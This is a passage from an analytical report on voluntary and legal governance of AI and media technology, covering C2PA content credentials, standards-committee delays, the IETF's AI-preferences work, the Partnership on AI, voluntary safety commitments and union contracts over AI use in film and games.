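Google joined C2PA's steering committee in February 2024, and Amazon and Meta followed that September. One would expect this of a coordination problem, because each large company that adopts a format makes it more useful to the others and makes a rival format less attractive. In May 2025 Scott Perry, who helped design C2PA's system for checking products, described the coalition as all the major technology companies except Apple (Trust over IP, *The C2PA Conformance Program*, 2025).

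In July 2026, TikTok moved up from general member to a seat on the steering committee, which governs C2PA. C2PA (2026) said that TikTok had by then labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, but this combines Content Credentials with watermarks and labels that creators add themselves. TikTok hasn't signed the EU's labelling code, so a company can help run the standard without making the code's promise about using it.

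C2PA had less control over how companies used the specification once it was public. For years, the Content Authenticity Initiative kept an interim list of trusted certificates, which a company could join by doing little more than emailing its certificate. C2PA replaced this with a conformance programme, soft-launched in June 2025. Companies apply, sign a legal agreement and show that their products meet the specification and its security requirements. C2PA then adds them to a public trust list. Kaptur (2026), a publication on visual technology, reported from an industry meeting in Toronto that by April 2026 only products that had passed could create signatures that would validate as trusted.

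Product makers bear much of the cost because they have to obtain certificates and secure their systems, and C2PA also planned to charge fees for the programme. At launch, C2PA let companies vouch for their own compliance because it had no way to audit them, though it intended to introduce independent checks later. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the highest security level. Sherif Hanna, a Google employee, co-chairs the task force that runs the programme, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Nothing suggests that Google received favourable treatment, but independent audits would give its competitors more reason to believe that it didn't.

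### What it costs to hold out

Even firms that want a common standard can waste a long time arguing over which one. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the rules for consensus standardization* (2012) models a committee as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until the other gives in.

A simplified version uses the payoffs in the table. Suppose each month of delay lowers each firm's payoff by 0.25. A firm gets 10 if it wins and 7 if it gives in, so it will wait another month only if the chance that its rival gives in during that month is at least 0.25/3, or about 8 per cent. In equilibrium, each firm gives in at about that rate, and the deadlock lasts six months on average. After subtracting 1.5 for the delay from the 8.5 average of winning and losing, each firm is left with 7, the same as if it had given in on the first day.

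Tossing a coin at the start would have given each firm 8.5 on average. Delay can still be useful in Farrell and Simcoe's full model, where only a proposal's sponsor knows how good it is. The sponsor of a better proposal holds out longer, so the committee is more likely to adopt it. Random choice may do better or worse than waiting, depending on how much quality matters compared with delay. A neutral party who can break a deadlock can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better. Reducing what each side gains from winning also shortens the delay. In the simplified version, halving the advantage of winning from 3 to 1.5 cuts the expected deadlock from six months to three.

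Simcoe tested whether commercial conflict slows real committees, using 2,601 proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) between 1993 and 2003. Proposals that became standards took an average of 774 days, compared with 595 days for those published as informational or experimental documents. These documents go through the same review but don't carry the IETF's endorsement, so companies have less reason to fight over them. Simcoe used them to estimate how much of the delay came from ordinary causes such as a slow chair.

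He measured commercial interest as the share of private-sector email domains on each committee's mailing list. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents. The private sector's share grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. When he compared only proposals within the same committee, the estimate fell to 5.4 days a point, or more than five months in total. Proposals with academic or non-profit authors also took longer, perhaps because those authors had less to offer in exchange for support.

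Companies weren't assigned to committees at random, so something else about commercially important technology could explain part of the delay. But the estimates at least compare standards with documents that went through much the same procedure.

C2PA published its first specification in January 2022, less than a year after its founding. The comparison with the IETF makes C2PA look better than it should, because C2PA's founders had chosen to join a body whose purpose they supported. Simcoe describes a model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which companies take a technology to the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users. A coalition of willing companies can agree quickly, but it then has to persuade everyone else to use the result.

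### Agreed but unevenly used

C2PA's count of more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications probably overstates how widely companies use the standard. Around the end of 2025, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* gave almost the same figure for its own community, without claiming that every member had a working product. Neither figure measures how often viewers can see a provenance record.

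In 2025, The Washington Post tested whether social platforms preserve Content Credentials. Reporters posted a video made by Sora, OpenAI's video generator, on eight platforms with the default settings. The file's credentials identified it as AI-generated and named OpenAI. According to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube displayed any sign of where the video came from. One video can't show how often platforms fail, but it shows that several members of C2PA weren't preserving a valid record from another member.

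Later accounts are more mixed. *Durable Content Credentials*, a March 2026 guide from the software company SoftwareSeni, listed Facebook, Instagram, X and WhatsApp as platforms that strip the record, but found that LinkedIn displayed it and TikTok partly preserved it. Results can vary by file format and upload method, which may explain some of the difference from the Post's test.

Platforms usually remove the record in a routine process that strips all embedded data. According to *Content Credentials*, by the marketing site Make Influence, the RAND Corporation observed in June 2026 that some platforms first read the record and use it to apply their own label. This is better for viewers than losing the information, but they have to trust the platform's label because they can no longer check the signature. YouTube introduced a "captured with a camera" notice in October 2024, but viewers see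 it only if they open the video's full description.

News organisations' own systems also cause problems, because older tools delete the record when a file arrives and converting a video to another format breaks the hash. At the Toronto meeting, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada and the European Broadcasting Union demonstrated a complete chain from a Sony camera through editing software to a video player. The chain worked because they had chosen compatible equipment for every stage. Kaptur reported that such a chain isn't yet possible in most newsrooms.

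A platform may also have good reason to agree to a standard but not to use it. Suppose preserving records costs a platform 3 and brings it 1 in reputation, while viewers and publishers gain 5. The net gain would be 3, but the platform would lose 2. It therefore has good reason to support the common format, which costs it little, while putting off rebuilding its upload system to preserve the records.

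Publishers have a clearer incentive to sign their work. A Norwegian study of about 2,000 news consumers in three countries found that provenance information increased trust in both the picture and its source, as Kaptur also reported. Trust rose most for the outlets people had trusted least. This is a mixed result for the public, since a valid signature doesn't make an unreliable outlet accurate.

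New laws have begun to change these incentives, though unevenly. The EU's marking and labelling duties, which began in August 2026, don't require C2PA's format. They apply to companies that make or use AI systems, so a platform that only hosts other people's videos has less reason to change. A California law passed in 2025 aims to close this gap. From January 2027, large platforms will have to tell users about provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, and they may not knowingly strip that data where they can feasibly keep it. The Post's test and the later accounts predate both sets of duties, so they can't show whether the laws work.

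### What WITNESS wanted

Human-rights groups had different worries from platforms and publishers. A person who films police violence may be in danger if the file reveals who made it. If audiences come to expect genuine footage to carry a record of its origin, they may also dismiss a video from someone whose phone can't create one. WITNESS pressed for a system that people could use without identifying themselves, and took part in C2PA's work on possible harms.

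WITNESS obtained much of what it wanted on identity. C2PA's core signature identifies the product that made the record, and the photographer can stay anonymous. Anyone who wants to claim authorship adds a second signature under a separate specification, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*. This outcome was not entirely due to WITNESS, because C2PA also had a practical reason to avoid vouching for claims about people that its products couldn't check.

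This protection may weaken in practice. Groups from the music, entertainment, advertising and news industries argued in a draft statement at the Toronto meeting that C2PA's signature wasn't enough. They wanted every tool for creative work to support the identity specification too. Nobody would have to use it, but publishers could start to treat unsigned work as suspect. That would hurt the anonymous witness even though the standard still allowed anonymity.

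WITNESS has also tried to limit how others use the standard. When the EU was drafting its code for general-purpose AI, WITNESS warned the Commission against promoting C2PA records as a way to manage copyright, because they weren't designed for that. The final code asks signatories to respect machine-readable opt-outs, a commitment that neither requires C2PA nor rules it out.

A technical standard could meet WITNESS's main request by leaving the photographer's name out of the core record, which required Adobe and Google to give up almost nothing. The second worry is harder to address, because no specification can make audiences believe footage that lacks a record.

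### Why Do Not Track failed

Do Not Track was technically much simpler than C2PA. A browser added one short line to each request for a web page, telling the site that the user didn't want to be tracked. Browser makers adopted it easily, and in September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, formed a group to define how sites should respond.

The group couldn't agree on what "tracking" meant. Privacy campaigners wanted companies to stop collecting data about people's browsing across the web. Advertisers were more willing to stop showing targeted advertisements but keep collecting much of the data. Each restriction that protected users also threatened revenue, so changing the definition to satisfy one side usually made it less acceptable to the other.

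Advertisers had seemed ready to compromise. In February 2012 an American industry alliance promised to honour a signal that users chose to send from their browsers. A few months later, Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default. The alliance then said its members didn't have to obey a signal that users hadn't chosen themselves. Its point about consent was reasonable, but money probably mattered too, because honouring the signal for every user of a popular browser could have cost advertisers far more than honouring it for a small minority. The alliance left the talks in September 2013, and the consortium closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work.

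Global Privacy Control, a later signal, shows that the technology wasn't the main obstacle. It also lets a browser send a simple request, but California treats that request as a legally valid instruction not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring such requests, among other things. Companies must now obey the signal in California, even if they wouldn't have agreed to it in a committee.

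### The unfinished standard for AI preferences

The IETF's work on AI preferences resembles Do Not Track more than C2PA. The IETF set up a working group in January 2025, according to *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* by the group's chairs, Nottingham and Krishnan (2025). The group's task is to let websites state how AI companies may use their content. The drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose AI helped prompt the work, because the code's signatories promise to respect such statements.

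In July 2025 the group still hoped to submit its drafts in August and wanted something "good enough to be shipped quickly", according to the minutes in IETF's *AI Preferences*. That September it moved the deadline to August 2026. A final call for objections then failed to produce consensus. By March 2026 the chairs had removed many of the disputed terms and were aiming for a "minimum viable product" (IETF's *Session Summary* (2026)).

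The disagreements were mostly about who would gain. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that some participants wanted a preference covering chatbots that fetch pages to answer questions, because this practice was replacing visits from search engines and hurting small publishers. Another participant objected that controlling how people use published information would break the bargain on which the open web rests. Others wanted the standard to list good reasons for ignoring a preference, such as research or accessibility, to reassure cautious libraries and universities. Opponents replied that a technical group had no mandate to write such exceptions.

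Keller and Thomson's August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, contained only two categories, training and search. Participants at the April meeting had favoured defining training to cover AI models in general, but the new draft covered only models used to generate synthetic content, which excludes a simple spam filter. Permission for search didn't extend to AI summaries, but it did allow a company to train models on a page if it used them only for search. Neither definition had the group's consensus yet, and the draft let each recipient decide whether to follow a preference.

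Some critics would rather the group didn't succeed. Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, argued in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access is a central benefit of an open internet. The crawlers that collect training data use much the same methods as tools for finding and preserving information. A restriction that publishers aim at a wealthy AI company could therefore also affect an archive, which has far less money to pay for permission.

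By early December 2026 the group had been working for about 22 months, less than the average of 774 days (about 25 months) in Simcoe's study. Its pace therefore isn't unusual for the IETF, although it has missed its own deadlines.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI meanwhile went ahead without it. The shared opt-out that Anthropic's Kevin Kelley proposed in October uses the working group's definition of training. A website owner writes an ordinary robots.txt rule but addresses it to an invented crawler name that stands for AI training in general. The rule can apply to only some pages, for example by refusing training on everything except a press kit. Existing crawlers can read such a rule with little change, as Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*.

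Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft. Cooper thinks it may become the standard in practice anyway, because publishers have good reason to use whatever the largest companies support. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists following a leader as an alternative to negotiating in a committee. Following a leader is usually faster, but the leader decides what to leave out.

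The companies could agree on this part because each already offered its own way to refuse training. A shared rule saves publishers from maintaining a separate entry for every crawler and developers from interpreting many different signals. Developers may still lose some data if the simpler method persuades more sites to opt out. If hosting companies switched the shared opt-out on by default, as some already do with other opt-outs, the four companies might react as advertisers did when Microsoft changed its browser.

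The companies backing the AI training opt-out rule haven't agreed on everything it will do. Microsoft will start following it on 1 February 2027 and retire an older opt-out method a month later, so sites that rely on the old method have to switch (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). At Google, the rule will also keep a site's pages out of some Gemini answers that draw on the web. Publishers who want to refuse training but still appear in those answers will need a separate Google setting (Phillips, 2026, *One Signal, Three Decisions*). OpenAI will keep its existing controls alongside the new one.

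The proposal also omits search, although Google and Microsoft hold almost all of the web search market and the working group had a provisional definition they could have used. Participants in the IETF talks had worried that a search engine could make permission to train a condition of appearing in its results. Publishers depend on search for readers, and AI summaries can answer a question without sending anyone to the publisher's site. A publisher who wants to appear in ordinary search results but not in AI summaries still has no common way to signal that.

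## Can a forum without sanctions change what companies do?

C2PA can keep a product off its trust list for not meeting the specification, but the Partnership on AI has no comparable power over members that ignore its advice.

### How the Partnership works

AI researchers from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft led the founding of the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Six directors from non-profit organisations joined the board the following year, according to the Partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

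The founding companies paid for the Partnership on AI at first. In 2025, corporate donors still supplied 53 per cent of its revenue and philanthropy 47 per cent, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Primary corporate funding goes towards general running costs so that donors can't steer particular programmes, but a company that dislikes the Partnership's work can still stop paying.

The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes a board with equal numbers of company and non-profit directors. The directors approve the overall strategy but don't decide what individual projects conclude. Later rules opened the company seats to firms other than the founders. An Apple executive chaired the board in 2025, and the partnership has since appointed leaders from the BBC's research department, the bank Capital One and the non-profit sector.

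The Partnership's staff write its recommendations after consulting partners, none of which can dictate the result. The recommendations therefore don't need every member's consent, but a company that never agreed to one has little reason to feel bound by it.

The partners listed in the annual report include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with industry critics such as the American Civil Liberties Union, Article 19 and WITNESS. Anthropic and xAI are absent. So are Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which were all members in 2020. The list doesn't show why, and organisations leave such bodies for many reasons, including a lack of staff time.

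In 2026 the Partnership on AI has published work on AI agents, independent testing, and how chatbot companies handle suicide and self-harm, according to its *Resource Library*. It also plans to open a public "Progress Hub" in spring 2027 to track what follows from international AI summits.

### Why Access Now left

The digital rights organisation Access Now joined about a year before it resigned, hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It already thought that ethical principles were only a first step and needed the support of binding safeguards.

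In its resignation letter of October 2020, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It valued the conversations with other members, but had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. Members' views also differed so much that the resulting publications were of little use to it. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. More governments were becoming open to such bans, so it decided to put its effort into pursuing them.

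The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied in VentureBeat (2020) that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies had made some incremental changes, and cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a competition to detect deepfakes. She also claimed that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name them.

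Taking part in a competition is weak evidence of the forum's influence, because both companies had their own reasons to want better detection. The unnamed examples could be stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check them.

Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case whether to take a position, based on where it could have the most impact. It had opposed algorithms that assess defendants before trial, but took no position on whether anyone should use facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, which may explain the difference, although there is no public evidence that either company blocked a position.

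In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, both companies said they would temporarily halt sales of facial recognition to American police. The timing suggests that public pressure achieved something the Partnership had not asked for. It also supports Access Now's decision to campaign elsewhere, though the halts were much less than the ban it wanted.

### The framework for synthetic media

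The best test of the Partnership on AI's influence is its later work on synthetic media (images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered). Its *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) contains 20 recommendations for organisations that build the tools, create the media or distribute it.

The drafting took a year. A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks, and more than 50 organisations helped refine the text. The Partnership on AI calls itself the "primary arbiter" of the wording, so the process was closer to the EU's method of expert drafting than to a negotiation in which each side had a veto.

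Ten organisations supported the framework at its launch, including Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI, TikTok and WITNESS. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later, according to Meedan, a technology non-profit that also joined. The framework eventually had 18 supporters. Each agreed to take part in discussions and contribute case studies on applying the framework.

The Partnership compares the framework to "a constitution, not a set of laws". It doesn't audit or certify supporters, and its published terms contain no penalty for ignoring a recommendation. A company that attended the meetings and submitted its case study would have met its specific duties even if it labelled very little.

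Suppose that being a supporter is worth 2 to a company in reputation, and that following the recommendations costs it 1 more than it would have spent anyway. If the Partnership removed supporters that didn't follow the recommendations, the company would spend the extra 1 to keep the 2. Because the Partnership doesn't remove them, the company can keep the 2 without spending the 1. The recommendations may still persuade its staff, but they give the company no financial reason to change.

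The wording also leaves companies a lot of discretion. Toolmakers should make "best efforts" to embed a record of origin in synthetic media. Distributors should disclose other people's synthetic media when they "confidently detect" it, so a platform with poor detection has less to disclose. Under a separate recommendation, platforms should look for synthetic media, but only the harmful kind.

### What the case studies show

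The supporters' case studies are more useful as practical advice than as evidence of compliance. The BBC used AI to swap the faces of interviewees who needed to stay anonymous. CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, considered using AI to hide a source's identity and decided against it. The framework allowed both choices, but another newsroom facing the same decision could learn from the broadcasters' reasoning.

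Supporters wrote these accounts themselves. The Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study Template* (2024) required them to describe their objectives but only suggested that they mention internal or external tensions over a policy. A company could therefore leave out a dispute between its safety and sales teams, even though describing it would have shown much more than the objectives did about whether the framework affected a decision.

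In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) drew the Partnership's lessons from all 18 organisations' case studies, which they called a "limited sample". They advised organisations to publish regular compliance reports, audit themselves and consider outside verification where the stakes are high, but companies can support the framework without doing any of this.

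### What would count as influence

As with the EU code, a fair test of the framework would compare supporters with similar companies that didn't join. Suppose supporters raised the share of AI media they labelled correctly from 20 to 35 per cent, while other platforms went from 20 to 32. The framework could then explain about 3 points of the supporters' 15-point gain. Internal records showing that a company adopted a costly measure because of the framework would also be good evidence.

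Nobody appears to have published such a comparison or records. The nearest evidence is an audit published in October 2025 by Indicator, an outlet that investigates online deception. Its reporters posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 (about 33 per cent). Every platform except Pinterest belongs to a company that supports the framework.

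A second audit in March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. It again found inconsistent results, with LinkedIn and Pinterest doing best. LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, supports the framework but Pinterest doesn't, so a platform can do relatively well without supporting it. However, with only one non-supporter in the sample, the audits can't measure the framework's effect.

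Some failures were coordination problems. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. *AI disclosure on social media*, by the news media standards body IPTC, concludes that the other three platforms weren't reading the metadata field that Meta used. The owners of all four platforms support the same framework, which mentions C2PA's format as one way to record an item's origin but doesn't require everyone to use it.

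The audits show that supporters often fail to label AI media, but not that they break the framework, because a platform that misses a video hasn't "confidently detected" it.

### The facial recognition talks that privacy groups left

In an earlier attempt by the US government, campaigners left and the talks went on without them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, announced the talks, on commercial facial recognition, in December 2013. According to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the aim was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". Companies could choose whether to adopt the code, but the Federal Trade Commission can take action against those that break their public promises.

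The talks began in February 2014. On 16 June 2015, the nine privacy advocates who had participated throughout withdrew together. They thought companies should often need a person's permission before using facial recognition on them. In their joint statement, published by EFF (2015), they said industry representatives had been unable to agree on any concrete situation where this rule should apply. The advocates couldn't even get agreement on what they considered a bare minimum, that people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies identifying them by name.

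Some companies already asked for permission before using facial recognition. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the advocates, said that trade associations had taken a less protective position than the companies they represented, according to CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*. An association may do this because it represents all its members, including those with the most to lose from a rule. A convener that negotiates only with associations can therefore miss a deal that several large companies would accept.

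Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America called the process inherently flawed because companies had "no incentive" to accept limits on their business, which she saw as the main problem (*Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, 2015). Without a law in prospect, companies that rejected the consent rule could carry on as before. This fits the threat theory, though we can't tell from the talks whether a credible bill would have changed the companies' position.

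Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, was still optimistic that the talks would produce strong standards. The remaining participants continued for another year. On 15 June 2016 they ended the process, and a group of them agreed on a document of "best practices", which sounds much weaker than the enforceable code NTIA had wanted.

Several of the advocates who had left joined other groups in rejecting the recommendations the same day. Their statement, in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016), called the recommendations "not worthy of being described as 'best practices'" and said the text confirmed the decision to withdraw. The advocates' departure prevented the companies from presenting the recommendations as accepted by privacy groups, but it didn't stop the recommendations or win the consent rule.

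Access Now also left the Partnership because of differences that further discussion seemed unlikely to resolve, but the two forums failed their critics in different ways. NTIA asked the parties to agree on rules, and they couldn't. The Partnership could keep its members together by taking no position on facial recognition, so companies and campaigners never had to settle the question there.

### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

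Companies' promises to governments are a better test of their conduct than the Partnership's advice, because the promises are public and written. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. This was about the easiest promise to check, since anyone can see whether a document exists. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, including all three Chinese companies.

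A company can also publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could promise much more by adopting what others have already published.

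These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Nuclear power is also a demanding standard for such a young industry. But vague wording makes conduct harder to judge, and many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

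Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments comes closer to measuring conduct. The 16 companies averaged 53 per cent overall, but the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten.

Differences between the companies, rather than the forum itself, may explain this. The members included the largest AI developers, which publish more about their models and have more staff to do it. Four of them founded the association in July 2023, the same month they made their commitments. Companies already more willing to comply may also have been more likely to join.

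The scores also depend on judgement. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team then settled the rest. Vague commitments caused much of the disagreement. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some detection of abuse.

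Companies did best on watermarking and provenance, with an average of 92 per cent, partly because half of them made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84 per cent. Indicator later found that platforms correctly labelled only a third of its test posts. The two figures measure different things, since a platform can ignore a mark that a toolmaker applied properly. A company can therefore keep a promise to develop labelling technology while viewers see few labels.

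The Partnership on AI has begun checking companies itself. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 model providers. Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) explains that the researchers divided four recommended practices into 19 smaller activities. The leading companies had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models and moderate progress in reporting incidents. The other companies had made only limited progress in reporting incidents.

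The public still doesn't know how common serious harms are. Providers put more effort into collecting feedback on security risks than on broader safety concerns, perhaps because security failures threaten the companies themselves. The report tracks whether companies follow the Partnership's advice, but it can't show whether the advice changed what they did.

Progress can also reverse. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The index had changed some of its questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean that every developer became more secretive.

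*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes part of the weakness of voluntary commitments to competition. When one company lowers its safety standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow, and each can revise its commitments alone. The study rated voluntary commitments "failing" on four of six aspects of governance and "strained" on the other two, while the EU AI Act failed on none. The ratings measure whether the arrangements are legitimate and well designed, not whether companies keep their word.

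Law may already be having more effect than forums without sanctions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, still thought the documents had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The timing suggests companies were responding to the deadlines, though they might have expanded the documents anyway as their models became more capable.

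### What a forum can do without sanctions

A forum can still give people who disagree a common vocabulary. The Partnership's framework distinguishes direct disclosure, such as a label that viewers can see, from indirect disclosure, such as metadata in the file. "We label AI content" could mean either, so the distinction lets a campaigner ask a platform specifically for visible labels, and the platform can't answer by pointing to metadata that hardly anyone sees.

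A forum without sanctions can also help prepare rules that others will enforce. The Partnership on AI (2024) describes its framework as a complement to regulation, not a substitute. The organization took part in work on the EU's code for general-purpose AI, and the US standards agency NIST cited one of its reports. The citation shows that officials found the report useful, but not that it changed a rule.

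The safety frameworks promised in Seoul are a clearer example of voluntary practice becoming law. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for violating their own. The EU code also requires signatories that follow its safety chapter to give their frameworks to the AI Office. Legislators could build on documents that companies had already written, and it was hard for those companies to argue that writing them was impossible.

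But a law based on companies' own promises inherits their vagueness. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would violate the California law. A developer that promises to pause training when a model passes a stated test could be fined for continuing, while one that promises only to "consider" pausing faces much less risk of a fine. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less unless the law also sets a minimum standard.

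## Do strikes and lawsuits win what codes do not?

A union can stop work and a copyright owner can sue, so either can make it expensive for a company to refuse a deal. The advocates who walked out of the American facial recognition talks had no such power. Strikes and lawsuits over AI have won far more money than any code, along with some very precise promises. But they have helped a narrower group, and the strikes put pressure on film studios and game publishers much more than on AI developers.

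### What the Hollywood strikes won

The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days, beginning on 2 May 2023. It had asked the studios to promise that AI would not write or rewrite scripts, and that AI output would not count as source material, since writers earn less for adaptations than for original work. It also wanted a ban on training AI with members' scripts. The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings about new technology.

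The contract that ended the strike gave the writers most of what they wanted, except on AI training. AI output doesn't count as literary or source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios also can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them when material they are given was generated by AI. On training, the guild only kept the right to argue that using members' scripts was unlawful.

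The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined the writers on strike on 14 July. The studios said they had already offered to protect actors' digital likenesses. The union said the offer would have let studios scan background actors, pay them for one day and reuse the scans forever, which the studios denied. According to SAG-AFTRA's summary of the final contract, producers must get informed consent to make or use a digital replica of a member, living or dead, and must pay for it. They also need consent if they prompt an AI system with a performer's name and features to create a "synthetic performer" with a recognisable eye, ear, nose or mouth.

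According to SAG-AFTRA, Fran Drescher, its president at the time, said the 118-day strike gave the union's negotiators the leverage to win its first AI protections. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but the writers' progress from annual meetings to binding rules supports her claim.

Union members also vote on their contracts, which directly measures whether the affected group accepts the deal. No code in the earlier cases had such a measure. SAG-AFTRA reported that 78 per cent of voters approved the 2023 contract on a turnout of 38 per cent, so about 30 per cent of eligible members voted for it.

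The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which negotiated for the employers, represents major studios, streaming services and production companies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amazon and Apple belong to it and also develop AI, but they bargained as producers of films and series. The contracts control how these companies use AI in their own productions. They don't stop a developer from training a model on a finished film, and a developer that employs no actors loses very little when actors stop work. The strikes are therefore good evidence that a union can get detailed AI rules from an employer, but weak evidence that it could get them from a developer such as OpenAI.

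### The video game strike

Video game performers struck against several large publishers from 26 July 2024 to 11 June 2025. The terms changed less than they had in Hollywood. Before the strike, the companies said they had offered everyone under the contract consent rights and fair pay for AI uses. The union replied that the offer treated some movement performers' work as mere data and so would have left them unprotected.

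The final agreement requires companies to get performers' consent for digital replicas and to disclose when they use them. Performers can also suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. Without that right, a publisher could have kept generating a striking actor's lines with a replica, and the next strike would have cost it much less.

During the strike, the union signed separate agreements with studios that accepted its AI terms, covering more than 100 games. These deals kept some performers in work, which made it easier to hold out. They also made it harder for the large publishers to argue that nobody could make a game under such terms, although a small studio with no plans to use replicas gave up little by signing.

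### What the 2026 contracts changed

The actors' 2023 contract ran until 30 June 2026. Talks on its replacement began on 9 February 2026 and ended in a tentative agreement on 2 May without a strike, about a month after the writers reached their own deal (TV Technology, *SAG-AFTRA, Studios Reach Tentative Agreement*, 2026).

The main change concerned synthetic performers that don't resemble any particular person, which the 2023 consent rules did not cover. RedShark News describes the new clause as requiring producers to show that an AI performer brings "significant additional value" before they use one. The union's own wording, in Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026), is softer: producers "do not intend" to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings such value "to the motion picture". An arbitrator may have to decide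 whether saving money counts, though the phrase "to the motion picture" suggests that it doesn't.

The clause has some force because, if the two sides can't agree on the use of a synthetic performer, the union can seek more in damages than a human would have earned, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Suppose an actor would cost $10,000 and a synthetic performer $2,000. If damages were capped at $10,000 and the union won half its cases, a producer who replaced the actor would expect to pay $2,000 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $7,000, which is still less than the actor would cost. With an award of $30,000, the expected cost would rise to $17,000.

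TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the union also won a ban on using performers' replicas to replace them during a strike, and a requirement that producers have an "articulable business reason" to scan anyone.

The union won all this without striking, but the memory of its 2023 strike may have helped. If another strike would cost the studios $500 million, and refusing the AI terms would make one 10 percentage points more likely, the studios should accept terms that cost up to $50 million. Performers who didn't hold a strike of their own have also won similar terms. SAG-AFTRA obtained AI protections in its television animation contracts in 2024 and agreed on consent and pay rules with advertisers in 2025.

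The actors' union may have given up some pay in exchange for other terms in the 2026 contract. Minimum pay rises by 3 per cent a year, compared with 7 per cent in the first year of the 2023 deal. The contract also lasts four years instead of the usual three. This gives actors firm rules until June 2030, but little chance to strike for better ones before then, however much the technology changes.

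### Anthropic's settlement with authors

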